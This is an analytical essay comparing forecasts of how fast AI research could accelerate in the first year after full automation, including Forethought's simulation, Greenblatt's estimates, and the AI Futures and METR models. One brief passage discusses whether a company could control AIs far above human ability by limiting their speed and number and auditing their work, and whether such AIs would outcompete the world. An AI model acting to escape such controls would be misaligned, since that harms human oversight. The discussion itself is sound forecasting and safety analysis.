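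With Davidson's quick guesses as inputs, the calculator gives software progress that is 3.3 times as fast. Software supplies half of AI progress, and compute, which does not speed up, supplies the other half, so overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. A year at that pace adds 2.1 to 2.6 orders of magnitude, close to Greenblatt's 25th percentile. But the calculator compares steady rates before and after automation, so it leaves out the burst a company would get from suddenly having hundreds of times as much research labour. The first year could therefore be faster, even if r is well below 1.

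### The forecasts side by side

The table puts the forecasts in the same units. Where a source gives only years of progress, the range comes from converting at 1 and 1.2 orders of magnitude per year.

| Forecast | Orders of magnitude in the first year | Years of AI progress | Compute | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | under 1 | under 1 | not the source of the gain | Labour can't easily replace experiment compute; no fixed time period |
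| Davidson, calculator | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.1 | growing | r below 1; leaves out the initial burst |
| Greenblatt, 25th percentile | 2.5 | 2 | grows 3.5-fold | Software averages 3 times the human pace |
| Forethought, run at the medians | 4.4 to 5.3 | 4.4 | fixed | Speed-up of 8, r of 1.2, limits 11 years away |
| Aschenbrenner | 5 or more | 4 to 5 | not counted | 10 times the human pace all year |
| Greenblatt, median | 6 | 5 | grows 3.5-fold | Starts at 15 times the human pace and slows |
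| Forethought, 18% of runs | 10 to 12 or more | 10 or more | fixed | High r and distant limits |
| Greenblatt, 75th percentile | 12 | 10 | grows 3.5-fold | Software averages 17 times the human pace |

The central forecasts range from about 4 to 6 orders of magnitude, but they share most of their reasoning, and all assume that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress only mildly. Davidson allows for a more severe slowdown in his estimate of a 10 to 40% chance of gaining 5 orders of magnitude on fixed hardware. Progress in AI 2027's scenario is faster than in any of the central forecasts. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that there is only about a 20% chance of progress faster than in that scenario.

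### Why the range is so wide

The table shows which inputs make the forecast range wide. Each row sets one input to the lowest and highest values that the Monte Carlo simulation allows and keeps the other three at their medians.

| Input | Lowest value | Years of progress in the first year | Highest value | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 | 32 | 6.7 |
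| r | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Distance to limits | 6 years | 3.4 | 16 years | 5.2 |
| p | 0.15 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

Either a small initial speed-up or a low r is enough to hold the first year's progress to about one year's worth, wherever the ceiling is. Very large gains require both a high r and a distant ceiling. With a median r, even an initial speed-up of 32 brings less than 7 years of progress, because r drops below 1 after 15 doublings, however quickly the company completes them. With an r of 3.6, software reaches the ceiling during the year, so the total depends on how far away the ceiling is. If it is 16 years of progress away, the first year brings almost 16 years of progress.

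One reader of the paper worked out by experiment why the simulation produces its two headline percentages. Three years of progress in one year requires software progress to be 6 times as fast as usual. If r stayed at 1, this would happen whenever the initial speed-up was above 6, and there is a 60% chance that it is. The chance that r is above 1 is about the same, and a high value of either can make up for a somewhat low value of the other. The ceiling lowers the resulting probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

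For ten years of progress, the same reader removed the ceiling and got a probability of about 60%, roughly the chance that r is above 1. Restoring the ceiling and setting r to 3.6 also gave about 60%, the chance that the ceiling is more than 10 years of progress away. Both conditions should therefore hold about 36% of the time, and the simulation gave 33% when r stayed constant until software reached the ceiling. The remaining drop to 18% comes from the assumption that r declines steadily as software improves.

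Nearly half of the chance of ten years of progress therefore depends on the shape of that decline, for which Davidson and Houlden have no evidence. Davidson agreed with the analysis. He added that even a straight-line decline might be too generous, since r could be 4 at full automation and still fall below 1 after a few orders of magnitude, while the limits are still far away.

The bounds on the inputs limit how extreme the forecasts can be. No run can exceed 16 years of progress, because the ceiling is never further away than that. The paper concludes that progress over a year won't be 30 times as fast as usual without a major change of paradigm, which follows directly from the choice of bounds. When Davidson extended the top of the range by 6 orders of magnitude, the chance of 15 years of progress in under four months rose from about 0 to about 10%. The least favourable combination of inputs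 gives 0.4 years of progress, slightly less than software contributes in an ordinary year.

Drawing the inputs independently also makes the results too narrow. The initial speed-up and r both depend on the weight on labour, so both should be high if extra research labour turns out to be very useful and low if experiment compute is the real constraint. Treating them as unrelated produces too many runs in which a high value of one offsets a low value of the other. Davidson and Houlden similarly draw r and p separately, although both depend on the same underlying quantities. They defend this choice on the grounds that their best evidence is about r itself, and they expect a more sophisticated method to make little difference compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

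Every run assumes that software had been doubling every 3 months and supplied half of recent progress. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind some estimates of the baseline could change them by close to an order of magnitude. The baseline affects a forecast in orders of magnitude much more than one in years of progress. If software had been doubling every 6 months, the median run would average 8.6 times the normal pace instead of 8.9, but the software gain would be 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of 5.3.

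### How much precision the numbers can bear

Davidson and Houlden say that at most one significant figure of their results should be taken seriously. The second figure is partly noise from the random draws, since the paper gives its baseline as 57% and 18% in one table and 56% and 17% in others. The summary rounds these to 60% and 20%.

Some readers objected to more than the rounding. One compared the paper to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10%. On this view, a forecast based on guesses should be presented as a guess too. Davidson replied that the model had few parameters and no complicated interactions that could magnify errors. He also said the calculation helped him understand what his own guesses implied. But he conceded part of the complaint, deleted the word "exactly" from the description of what the paper forecasts, and regretted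 following reviewers who had found his earlier caveats excessive.

Davidson has the stronger argument about method. The median run and the table of extremes show things people would be unlikely to guess, such as how little p matters and how much the ceiling matters long before software reaches it. The critics are right that the percentages describe the authors' beliefs rather than frequencies, and a reader with different beliefs about r should use different percentages.

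An exchange about one step in the estimate of r shows how easily that could happen. A commenter asked how the model could treat smarter researchers as a larger number of ordinary ones. Davidson calculated that his median inputs imply research goes 4 times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective training compute. His separate estimate, based on a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's figures for capability, was only 2.2 times. He thought the gap suggested that he had given too much weight to gains in capability, but the second estimate also had problems. For example, it implied that doubling training compute was worth less than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong to him.

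If 2.2 is right, a doubling of training efficiency would be equivalent to about 1.1 doublings of the workforce, rather than the 2 that Davidson and Houlden assume. Their chain of adjustments would then end with r at about 0.7, so progress would slow from the first day, and the year would bring roughly 2 years of progress instead of 4.4. Changing this one contested conversion factor would therefore move the forecast from near Greenblatt's median to below his 25th percentile.

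The simulation also leaves out possibilities that no choice of inputs would capture. Davidson and Houlden say that superhuman AI might find a radically new paradigm, or the current one might stop yielding progress soon after full automation, so they expect to underestimate the chances of both very large and very small gains. Davidson also agreed with another commenter that the model doesn't account for where new training data would come from. Much recent progress used text that already existed on the internet, but automated researchers would have to build training environments and examples themselves. He called this omission one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking on the subject.

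Greenblatt defends precise numbers on other grounds. In the 2026 essay, he admits that his probabilities are unstable and that he changed some of them noticeably within a week, but he thinks rounding them to the nearest 5 or 10% would make them slightly worse. A probability can be his best current guess even if he is likely to change it soon.

### What the record of past forecasts suggests

Nobody can yet check forecasts of the first year, but predictions of AI benchmark scores a year ahead have mostly held up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their one bad miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills,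 where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The larger errors were all underestimates.

Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a prediction, made in early 2026, of how long a software task AI could complete half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours and the 80th percentile was 40. Within about a month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. Greenblatt also underestimated AI on software tasks that have easily checked results and need few new ideas. He had expected it to manage such tasks at about 4 times the length of those in METR's tests, but in his 2026 essay for Redwood Research he put the figure at about 20 times.

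This record is a reason to distrust the low end of forecasts about when AI will reach a given level. It is much weaker evidence about the first year after full automation, because a forecaster who got the date of automation wrong could still be right about what follows. METR's finding that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by more than Greenblatt expected is more relevant. If forecasters have also underestimated the initial speed-up at full automation, and it is 16 instead of 8, the median run gives 5.9 years of progress instead of 4.4. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.7 changes the result by more than that, and none of the forecasts scored so far tests r.

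## What changes when research judgement and training time are modelled separately?

Forethought's main simulation treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, and it assumes that every discovery makes the AIs more productive immediately. The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, models research judgement separately. Since August 2026, it has also simulated the training runs that turn a discovery into a better AI.

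### Experiments multiplied by judgement

The model splits a company's research effort into two factors:

research effort = T × X

X is experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company completes. T is research taste, which determines how much the company gains from each experiment.

Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which the model combines using the CES formula with a ρ of about −0.15. Each extra coder therefore adds less when the number of chips is fixed. The limit on these gains is very uncertain, as the project's 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2x to about 200x.

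In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the output of the CES formula, so a company that doubles its taste makes twice as much progress from the same experiments. This is the main structural difference from models in which all research labour goes into the formula, and it means that a shortage of chips does not limit the gains from better taste.

The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. A survey of 12 people roughly supports a constant ratio within the human range, but the model also applies it far outside that range. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 50, and nobody knows whether ideas 50 times as good as a typical researcher's exist.

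Software then improves at a rate of

g = constant × T × X × S^(−β)

where S is software efficiency and β, as in Forethought's model, describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. The AIs' taste rises with effective compute, doubling m times for each doubling of it. If chips and throughput stay fixed, effective compute grows only as fast as software, and the growth rate becomes

g = constant × S^(m − β)

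Better taste alone accelerates progress if m is greater than β. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity" and considers it the usual route to a very fast takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence.

Eli Lifland's median settings in December 2025 put m at 0.248, which means that taste doubles for every four doublings of effective compute. They put β at 0.315, so ideas become 2.4 times as hard to find over the same four doublings. Software then improves at 83% of its earlier pace.

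The project reports this result in terms of uplift, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than it would with humans alone at the same stage. Each doubling of uplift takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, or about 20% longer in the median case. Because one doubling of uplift covers four doublings of software, each software doubling takes only about 5% longer than the one before.

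The ratio m/β plays the same role as r, the returns to software research. It is 0.79 at Lifland's medians, compared with Forethought's starting value of 1.2 for r. These values are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, but in both models the side is quite uncertain. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, while Forethought's range for r implies acceleration about 58% of the time.

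### Why the AI 2027 model was faster

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimated how much the AIs at each milestone would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Time with AI |
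|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The first row also includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median researcher. Superintelligence applies a similar standard to every cognitive task. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year.

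Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a speed-up of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. Listing separate gains had given 417, but they thought this was too high and put more trust in two survey-based methods, which gave 26 and 24. Their figure is not far from Greenblatt's 15.

The 19 years come from a short argument about diminishing returns. The starting assumption is that about 10 years of research would lead to an AI as good as the median researcher, and 5 more to one as good as the best. Cumulative research would grow 1.5-fold between those two points. The next gap is twice as large, so research has to grow by 1.5², or 2.25-fold, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years. If the speed-up rises steadily from 25 to 250 during those 19 years of work, the AIs finish it in 0.3 years.

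In that model, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model the figure is 1.2, mainly because the project changed its estimate of how quickly AIs improve at research taste. It based the new estimate on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures. Only 17% of the new simulations accelerate as strongly as the old model did at its median settings.

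The new model still gives a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the old median. (This is separate from the 38% of simulations in which taste alone causes acceleration.) The chance stays this high partly because the new model lets the company's compute grow, while the old one froze it. A company whose progress would otherwise stall can continue as it adds chips, so very slow takeoffs also become less likely.

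Lifland expects faster progress than his model predicts. With his settings, 26% of runs went from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Lifland himself put the chance of making this transition in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, as well as a company's ability to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

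Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated more strongly than AI 2027's median, about twice the share among all simulations. Settings that make automation very useful tend to produce the coder sooner and speed up progress afterwards. Kokotajlo doubts this correlation, however, because a company that automates its research later will have far more chips when it does.

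### Turning milestones into orders of magnitude

All these results are times between milestones. To compare them with Greenblatt's forecast, we need to know how much effective compute grows between the milestones and how much of that growth a company achieves in twelve months. We also have to measure from the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland's 30% is for a period that starts at the automated coder, an earlier milestone, so it isn't a probability for the first year after full automation.

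By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher has about 3.7², or 14, times the taste of the best human, which is 3.8 doublings. Each doubling of taste takes four doublings of effective compute, so going from the best human's level to the superintelligent researcher's takes roughly 15 doublings, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. A company that did this in exactly a year would gain somewhat less than Greenblatt's median of 6 orders of magnitude.

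For a second comparison, suppose the growth formula starts with research at Greenblatt's 15 times the human pace, from his baseline of 0.66 orders of magnitude a year, and compute stays fixed. With Lifland's median values for m and β, software gains about 6 orders of magnitude in the first year, even though progress slows from the first day. If research starts at 8 times the human pace, the gain is 3.9 orders of magnitude. If taste instead improved fast enough to match AI 2027's 0.7, software would become infinitely good under the formula within two months, so the year's total would depend entirely on where the limits are.

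These calculations leave out training time, further gains in coding and, in the slower cases, the limits of software. But they show that a forecast as high as Greenblatt's doesn't require taste-driven acceleration if the initial speed-up is large.

### How fast does taste improve?

Lifland told AXRP that the most important number for a fast takeoff is how quickly AIs gain research taste as their general capabilities improve, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. In August 2026 he revised the project's estimates of two parameters after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests AI research taste. The parameters are the slope, which describes how fast AIs' taste improves through the human range and beyond, and the ratio between the taste of top and median researchers.

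The evaluation also influenced the first estimates by Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead. Kokotajlo's slope was already higher than either of theirs, so he did not change it.

| Forecaster | Slope | Top researcher's taste compared with the median | Length of each doubling of uplift compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | about 7% longer |
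| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | about 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | about 4 times | about 11% shorter |

The last column is a rough calculation for August. It assumes that m rises in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the taste ratio, and it keeps β at Lifland's December value for everyone. Under these assumptions, three colleagues who use the same model and much the same evidence disagree about whether taste alone would make progress accelerate.

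In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. The evaluation was still unpublished when the forecasters used it. A single result also doesn't show how much each generation of models improves on the last. Anthropic's test of how well its models choose the next research step compared only two generations, which is little evidence for extrapolating far beyond human ability.

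Public tests can also make an AI lose marks for having better judgement than human experts. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, for example, is built from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences about research proposals. It concentrates on cases where people agree, and scores a model by how often it agrees with them. Such a test can show that an AI's judgement has reached the human level, but measuring judgement above that level requires predictions about experiments whose results nobody knows yet.

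Research judgement may also become outdated. Researchers learn which ideas are promising by running experiments, and some of that knowledge stops applying when methods change. If AIs changed the methods of AI research every few weeks, they would have to keep running experiments just to maintain their judgement. The shortage of chips would then limit their judgement too, because it limits how many experiments they can run.

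### Automation without superhuman taste

The model that Thomas Kwa built for METR in February 2026 leaves taste out as a separate skill. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Software grows at a rate of

g = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much labour into each of the others, and at 99% they can put in a hundred times as much.

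The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the run. The share never reaches 100%, so some human work always remains and slows research.

Kwa's values for α lie between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of the work makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would be with the same compute and no automation. The top of that range is a third of Greenblatt's factor of 15. Most of the later growth in Kwa's model comes from compute, which he assumes will keep growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

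The median run passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient in most runs. Kwa puts the top of the efficiency range at 10 million-fold in his summary but at 100 million-fold in his list of observations.

These totals cover about nine years rather than only the first. Software efficiency grows 5-fold a year at the start of the simulation, and nine years at that rate would bring 6.3 orders of magnitude. Many of Kwa's runs average no more than this starting rate, because growth in staff and chips slows and discoveries get harder to make.

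Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when automation will arrive, and says that progress afterwards could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. He also made several deliberately conservative assumptions. His results are most useful for showing how much a fast first year depends on what he left out. Automating nearly all of today's research tasks, with no improvement in judgement and people still doing the rest, would produce far less than 6 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year.

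### Waiting for the next training run

AI 2027's forecast assumes that a company could use improved algorithms to train better AIs almost immediately. Some improvements take effect quickly, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running an existing model. But a new architecture or pretraining method doesn't help the AI researchers until the company has trained a model with it.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much retraining would delay the acceleration of AI research, and puts a frontier training run at about three months. In Davidson's example, software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle of research and training to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which a company can achieve by using one more doubling of training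 efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, the company would need two, and a very fast explosion would go half as fast.

This argument assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also tried a spreadsheet model in which automation arrives while training still takes 100 days and software research is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good in that model, and includes results for a 30-day run where he gave them.

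| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With a 100-day initial run | With a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion last more than three times as long. Only very aggressive assumptions finish it within ten months.

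Davidson and Houlden's later simulation includes a variant with retraining, which barely changes their estimated chances of three or ten years of progress within a year. This is because the company in the variant shortens its training runs as progress speeds up, as in Davidson's first argument, and because progress hardly accelerates in their median case. With an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, even if r never fell. One more doubling for retraining adds 5% to that number.

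When the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly in August 2026, takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely. This fits Davidson's analysis, since retraining adds the most time in the simulations that would otherwise accelerate fastest. Halstead took the project's earlier omission as a warning that other delays might be missing too. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore requires the climb from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts to take at least six months.

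The first year's gain depends heavily on how long a training run takes on the day of full automation. In Forethought's median run, software completes 35.5 doublings in the year. If a 100-day training run finished on the last day, the resulting model could use only methods discovered by day 265, when software had doubled about 28 times. If every improvement needed retraining, the gain would fall from 4.4 years of progress to 3.5, and it would fall further because the AI researchers would also have been working with outdated models all year.

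The company could reduce the delay by training with less compute. Cutting a 100-day run to about 12 days on the same chips would use an eighth of the compute and lose three doublings, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, of effective compute. Retraining might therefore lower a central forecast of 6 orders of magnitude by about one. Retraining delays are a bigger problem for a forecast of 12 orders of magnitude, because it requires each generation of AI researchers to build a better one within weeks.

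## What would six orders of magnitude of effective compute buy?

More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI, run each copy faster, or train a more capable one. A forecast of six orders of magnitude doesn't specify how much of each the company would get. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that chips that could run a million AIs with an IQ of 140 could instead run just over 3 million with an IQ of 90. The larger group might be better for customer service, but probably not for research.

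### Greenblatt's exchange rate

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposes that each order of magnitude of effective compute would give 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. (On a normal curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and one in 44 is more than two.) He describes the ability estimate as a bit above 1, with huge error bars. He also proposes that each order of magnitude would improve the AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, so an AI that matched the 1,000th-best software engineer would then match the 50th-best.

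A company would gain little by focusing entirely on ability. Greenblatt guesses that this would raise the 1.2 only to 1.3 or 1.4. Some improvements only make an AI cheaper or faster to run, so the company gets extra copies and speed without giving up any ability. The company must also fit several training runs into the year, which favours smaller models that run faster.

He starts from the workforce he expects at full automation: 20,000 AI copies running at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, or half a standard deviation below the best. Six orders of magnitude of effective compute multiply the number of copies by roughly 1,000, to 20 million. Speed rises by a factor of 1.25^6, or about 4, to 200 times human speed. Ability rises by 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 standard deviations, which puts the AIs 6.7 standard deviations above the best human researcher.

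The table applies the same rates to his 25th and 75th percentiles. It uses the square root of 10 in place of 3, as Greenblatt does, so two orders of magnitude give ten times as many copies.

| | At full automation | After 2.5 orders of magnitude | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 360,000 | 20 million | 20 billion |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 87 times | 200 times | 730 times |
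| Equivalent number of people | 1 million | 31 million | 4 billion | 15 trillion |
| Ability in AI research, compared with the best human | 0.5 standard deviations below | 2.5 above | 6.7 above | 13.9 above |
| The same, using rank | tenth-best | best of 180 Earths | best of 6 million Earths | best of 400 trillion Earths |

The AI Futures Project's milestones show how different these outcomes are. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* places its superintelligent AI researcher above the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its median and best researchers. Greenblatt puts that gap at about 3 standard deviations, so this milestone is about 6 above the best researcher. His median year gets just past it, while a year at his 25th percentile gets less than halfway. For full superintelligence, the gap is measured across a whole profession, where the best person is about 5 standard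 deviations above the median. That milestone is therefore about 10 standard deviations above the best person, and only the 75th percentile outcome reaches it.

Greenblatt thinks the AIs in his median forecast for the year would outcompete the rest of the world at any work limited by thinking. He gives them about a 50% chance of making technological progress as transformative as building things atom by atom within another year. He also thinks a company might just barely be able to control AIs 4 standard deviations above the human range if it limited their speed and number and had people audit much of their work. By his conversion between effective compute and standard deviations, AIs pass that level after about four orders of magnitude of progress, which is between his 25th percentile and his median.

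The last column is hard to believe. The number of copies multiplied by their speed rises 15 million-fold while the company's chips grow only 3.5-fold, so an hour of human-equivalent thinking would need about 4 million times less computation. If the first automated researchers use as much computation as a brain, as Davidson and Houlden assume, their successors would far surpass a human expert while using only about 240 million operations a second. Greenblatt expects much tighter limits on such savings than on gains in ability. After 12 orders of magnitude, a company would probably have far fewer copies than the table shows.

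### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt based his figure on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. He converted their exam percentiles into standard deviations and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. It had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so ability rose by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

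The gains between OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest a similar figure. Scores rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3, in Codeforces programming contests and on the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. OpenAI said that o3 used 10 times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was about as large. But he counts only reinforcement learning compute. Total training compute probably grew less than tenfold at each step, so the gain per order of magnitude of total compute may have been larger. On the other hand, companies had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, and the first gains may have been unusually easy.

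Comparisons with human brains suggest a much higher rate. People whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. About 20 increases of 12% would make a brain ten times as large and add 6 standard deviations of IQ. If a larger network also needs proportionally more data, ten times the compute supports a network only about three times as large, and the gain falls to 3. Greenblatt's range is 2 to 6.

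This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that human brains vary in size by less than a factor of 2, which is tiny by the standards of AI scaling laws. A correlation of 0.3 also means brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ. Even that 9% may partly reflect ageing and harmful mutations, which can shrink a brain and also make it work less well.

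AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt reads this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for less than 3 times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs in general took longer to cross the human range. AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves as it plays, and Greenblatt thinks the rate might be closer to 1 without that search. He bases his estimate mostly on the language models and raises it a little because of the brain and Go comparisons.

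Newer results suggest a gain of about 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude of effective compute, or slightly less. On a virology test, the best AI rose from the 43rd percentile of human experts in 2023 to the 94th in April 2025. A reader of Greenblatt's essay converted this into 0.9 standard deviations a year. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* cites TrackingAI, a project that gives AI models IQ tests, including questions they are unlikely to have seen in training. Scores on those questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the virology results imply about 0.8 standard deviations per order of magnitude and the IQ results 0.8 to 1.1. At 0.8, six orders of magnitude would put AIs 4.3 standard deviations above the best human instead of 6.7.

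The same post nevertheless prefers a guess of 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, per tenfold increase in effective compute, with a range from 25 to 100 points. AI's success rate on a typical benchmark climbs from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold, and people's success rate on a typical IQ question makes the same climb over about 50 IQ points. The post equates the two, and treats the TrackingAI scores as a lower bound because AI's skills are so uneven. But the tenfold figure depends partly on how widely a benchmark's designers chose to spread the difficulty of its questions, so the direct measurements deserve more weight.

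Tests may still exaggerate how well AI can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index.

### Standard deviations or rank?

The choice between Greenblatt's two scales matters most far above the human range. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone two above ranks about 50,000th, a 6-fold improvement. Moving from three to four standard deviations improves the rank more than 40-fold, from 2,700th to 63rd. The best person in the profession is roughly five standard deviations above the median. We would have to search about 500 Earths to find someone at six, and about 400,000 to find someone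 at seven.

Let E be the gain in effective compute in orders of magnitude, and let a be a constant that sets the rate of improvement. On the rank scale, the fraction of people who outperform the AI falls as 10^(−aE). On the standard deviation scale, it falls roughly as 10^(−(aE)²), which is much faster when E is large. After six orders of magnitude, the AI on the rank scale would match the best researcher from 6 million Earths, who would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the best on ours. On the standard deviation scale, it would be 6.7 standard deviations above our best, a level that would take more than 10^24 Earths to find in a person. This second comparison can't be taken literally, since Greenblatt thinks human variation runs out at 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median.

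He prefers standard deviations because of a guess about Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude past the point of beating the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Going from the best human to that player would take about 7 orders of magnitude if each brought a 20-fold gain in rank, but only about 2.5 if each brought a gain of 1.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation scale therefore fits his guess much better, though nobody has trained such a program.

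Near the top of the human range, he trusts the rank scale more, because AIs have historically passed the best humans more slowly than the standard deviation scale predicts. Using rank changes the low end of his forecast most. On the rank scale, the AIs would be only 0.8 standard deviations above the best human researcher after 2.5 orders of magnitude, about a third of the lead in the table.

### Extrapolating from the median researcher to the best

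Greenblatt's second method starts from years of AI progress instead of effective compute. If AI at the ordinary pace takes 2 years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, 5 more years of progress would cover 2.5 gaps of that size. At 3 standard deviations per gap, the gain would be 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from the exchange rate. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the 2-year figure is only illustrative.

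AI will already be speeding up research by the time it crosses this gap, so the calculation has to allow for that. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AI goes from the median to the best during 2027, while progress runs at 3 times its ordinary pace. Crossing the gap therefore takes three years of ordinary progress. The forecast for the first year is five years of ordinary progress, which covers only 5/3, or 1.7, gaps, a gain of about 5 standard deviations. Dividing by the single calendar year would give five gaps, because it would treat the earlier acceleration as part of the ordinary pace.

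Forecasters can't use this method properly until AI has crossed the gap. Greenblatt's examples imply that going two gaps beyond the best researcher would take 4 to 6 years of ordinary progress. AI 2027 estimated 19 years for the same step, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. Its estimate is higher partly because it held staff and chips fixed.

Forecasters also disagree about the size of the gap between a company's median and best employees. Commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt guessed that the best employee is about 10 times as good as the median one at using compute for research. An AI two gaps above the best employee would then be 100 times as good as that employee. With the AI Futures Project's ratio of about 4, it would be only 16 times as good.

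### How far the translation can stretch

In some fields, extra ability soon stops helping. Even the cleverest person can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Greenblatt suggests judging each field by how much more its best people achieve than its merely good ones. In AI research the difference is large, so he doesn't expect returns to collapse just above the human range. But 6 standard deviations beyond the best person is further than the distance from the median to the best. Equal steps on such a scale also may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes this point about IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as going from 85 to 100.

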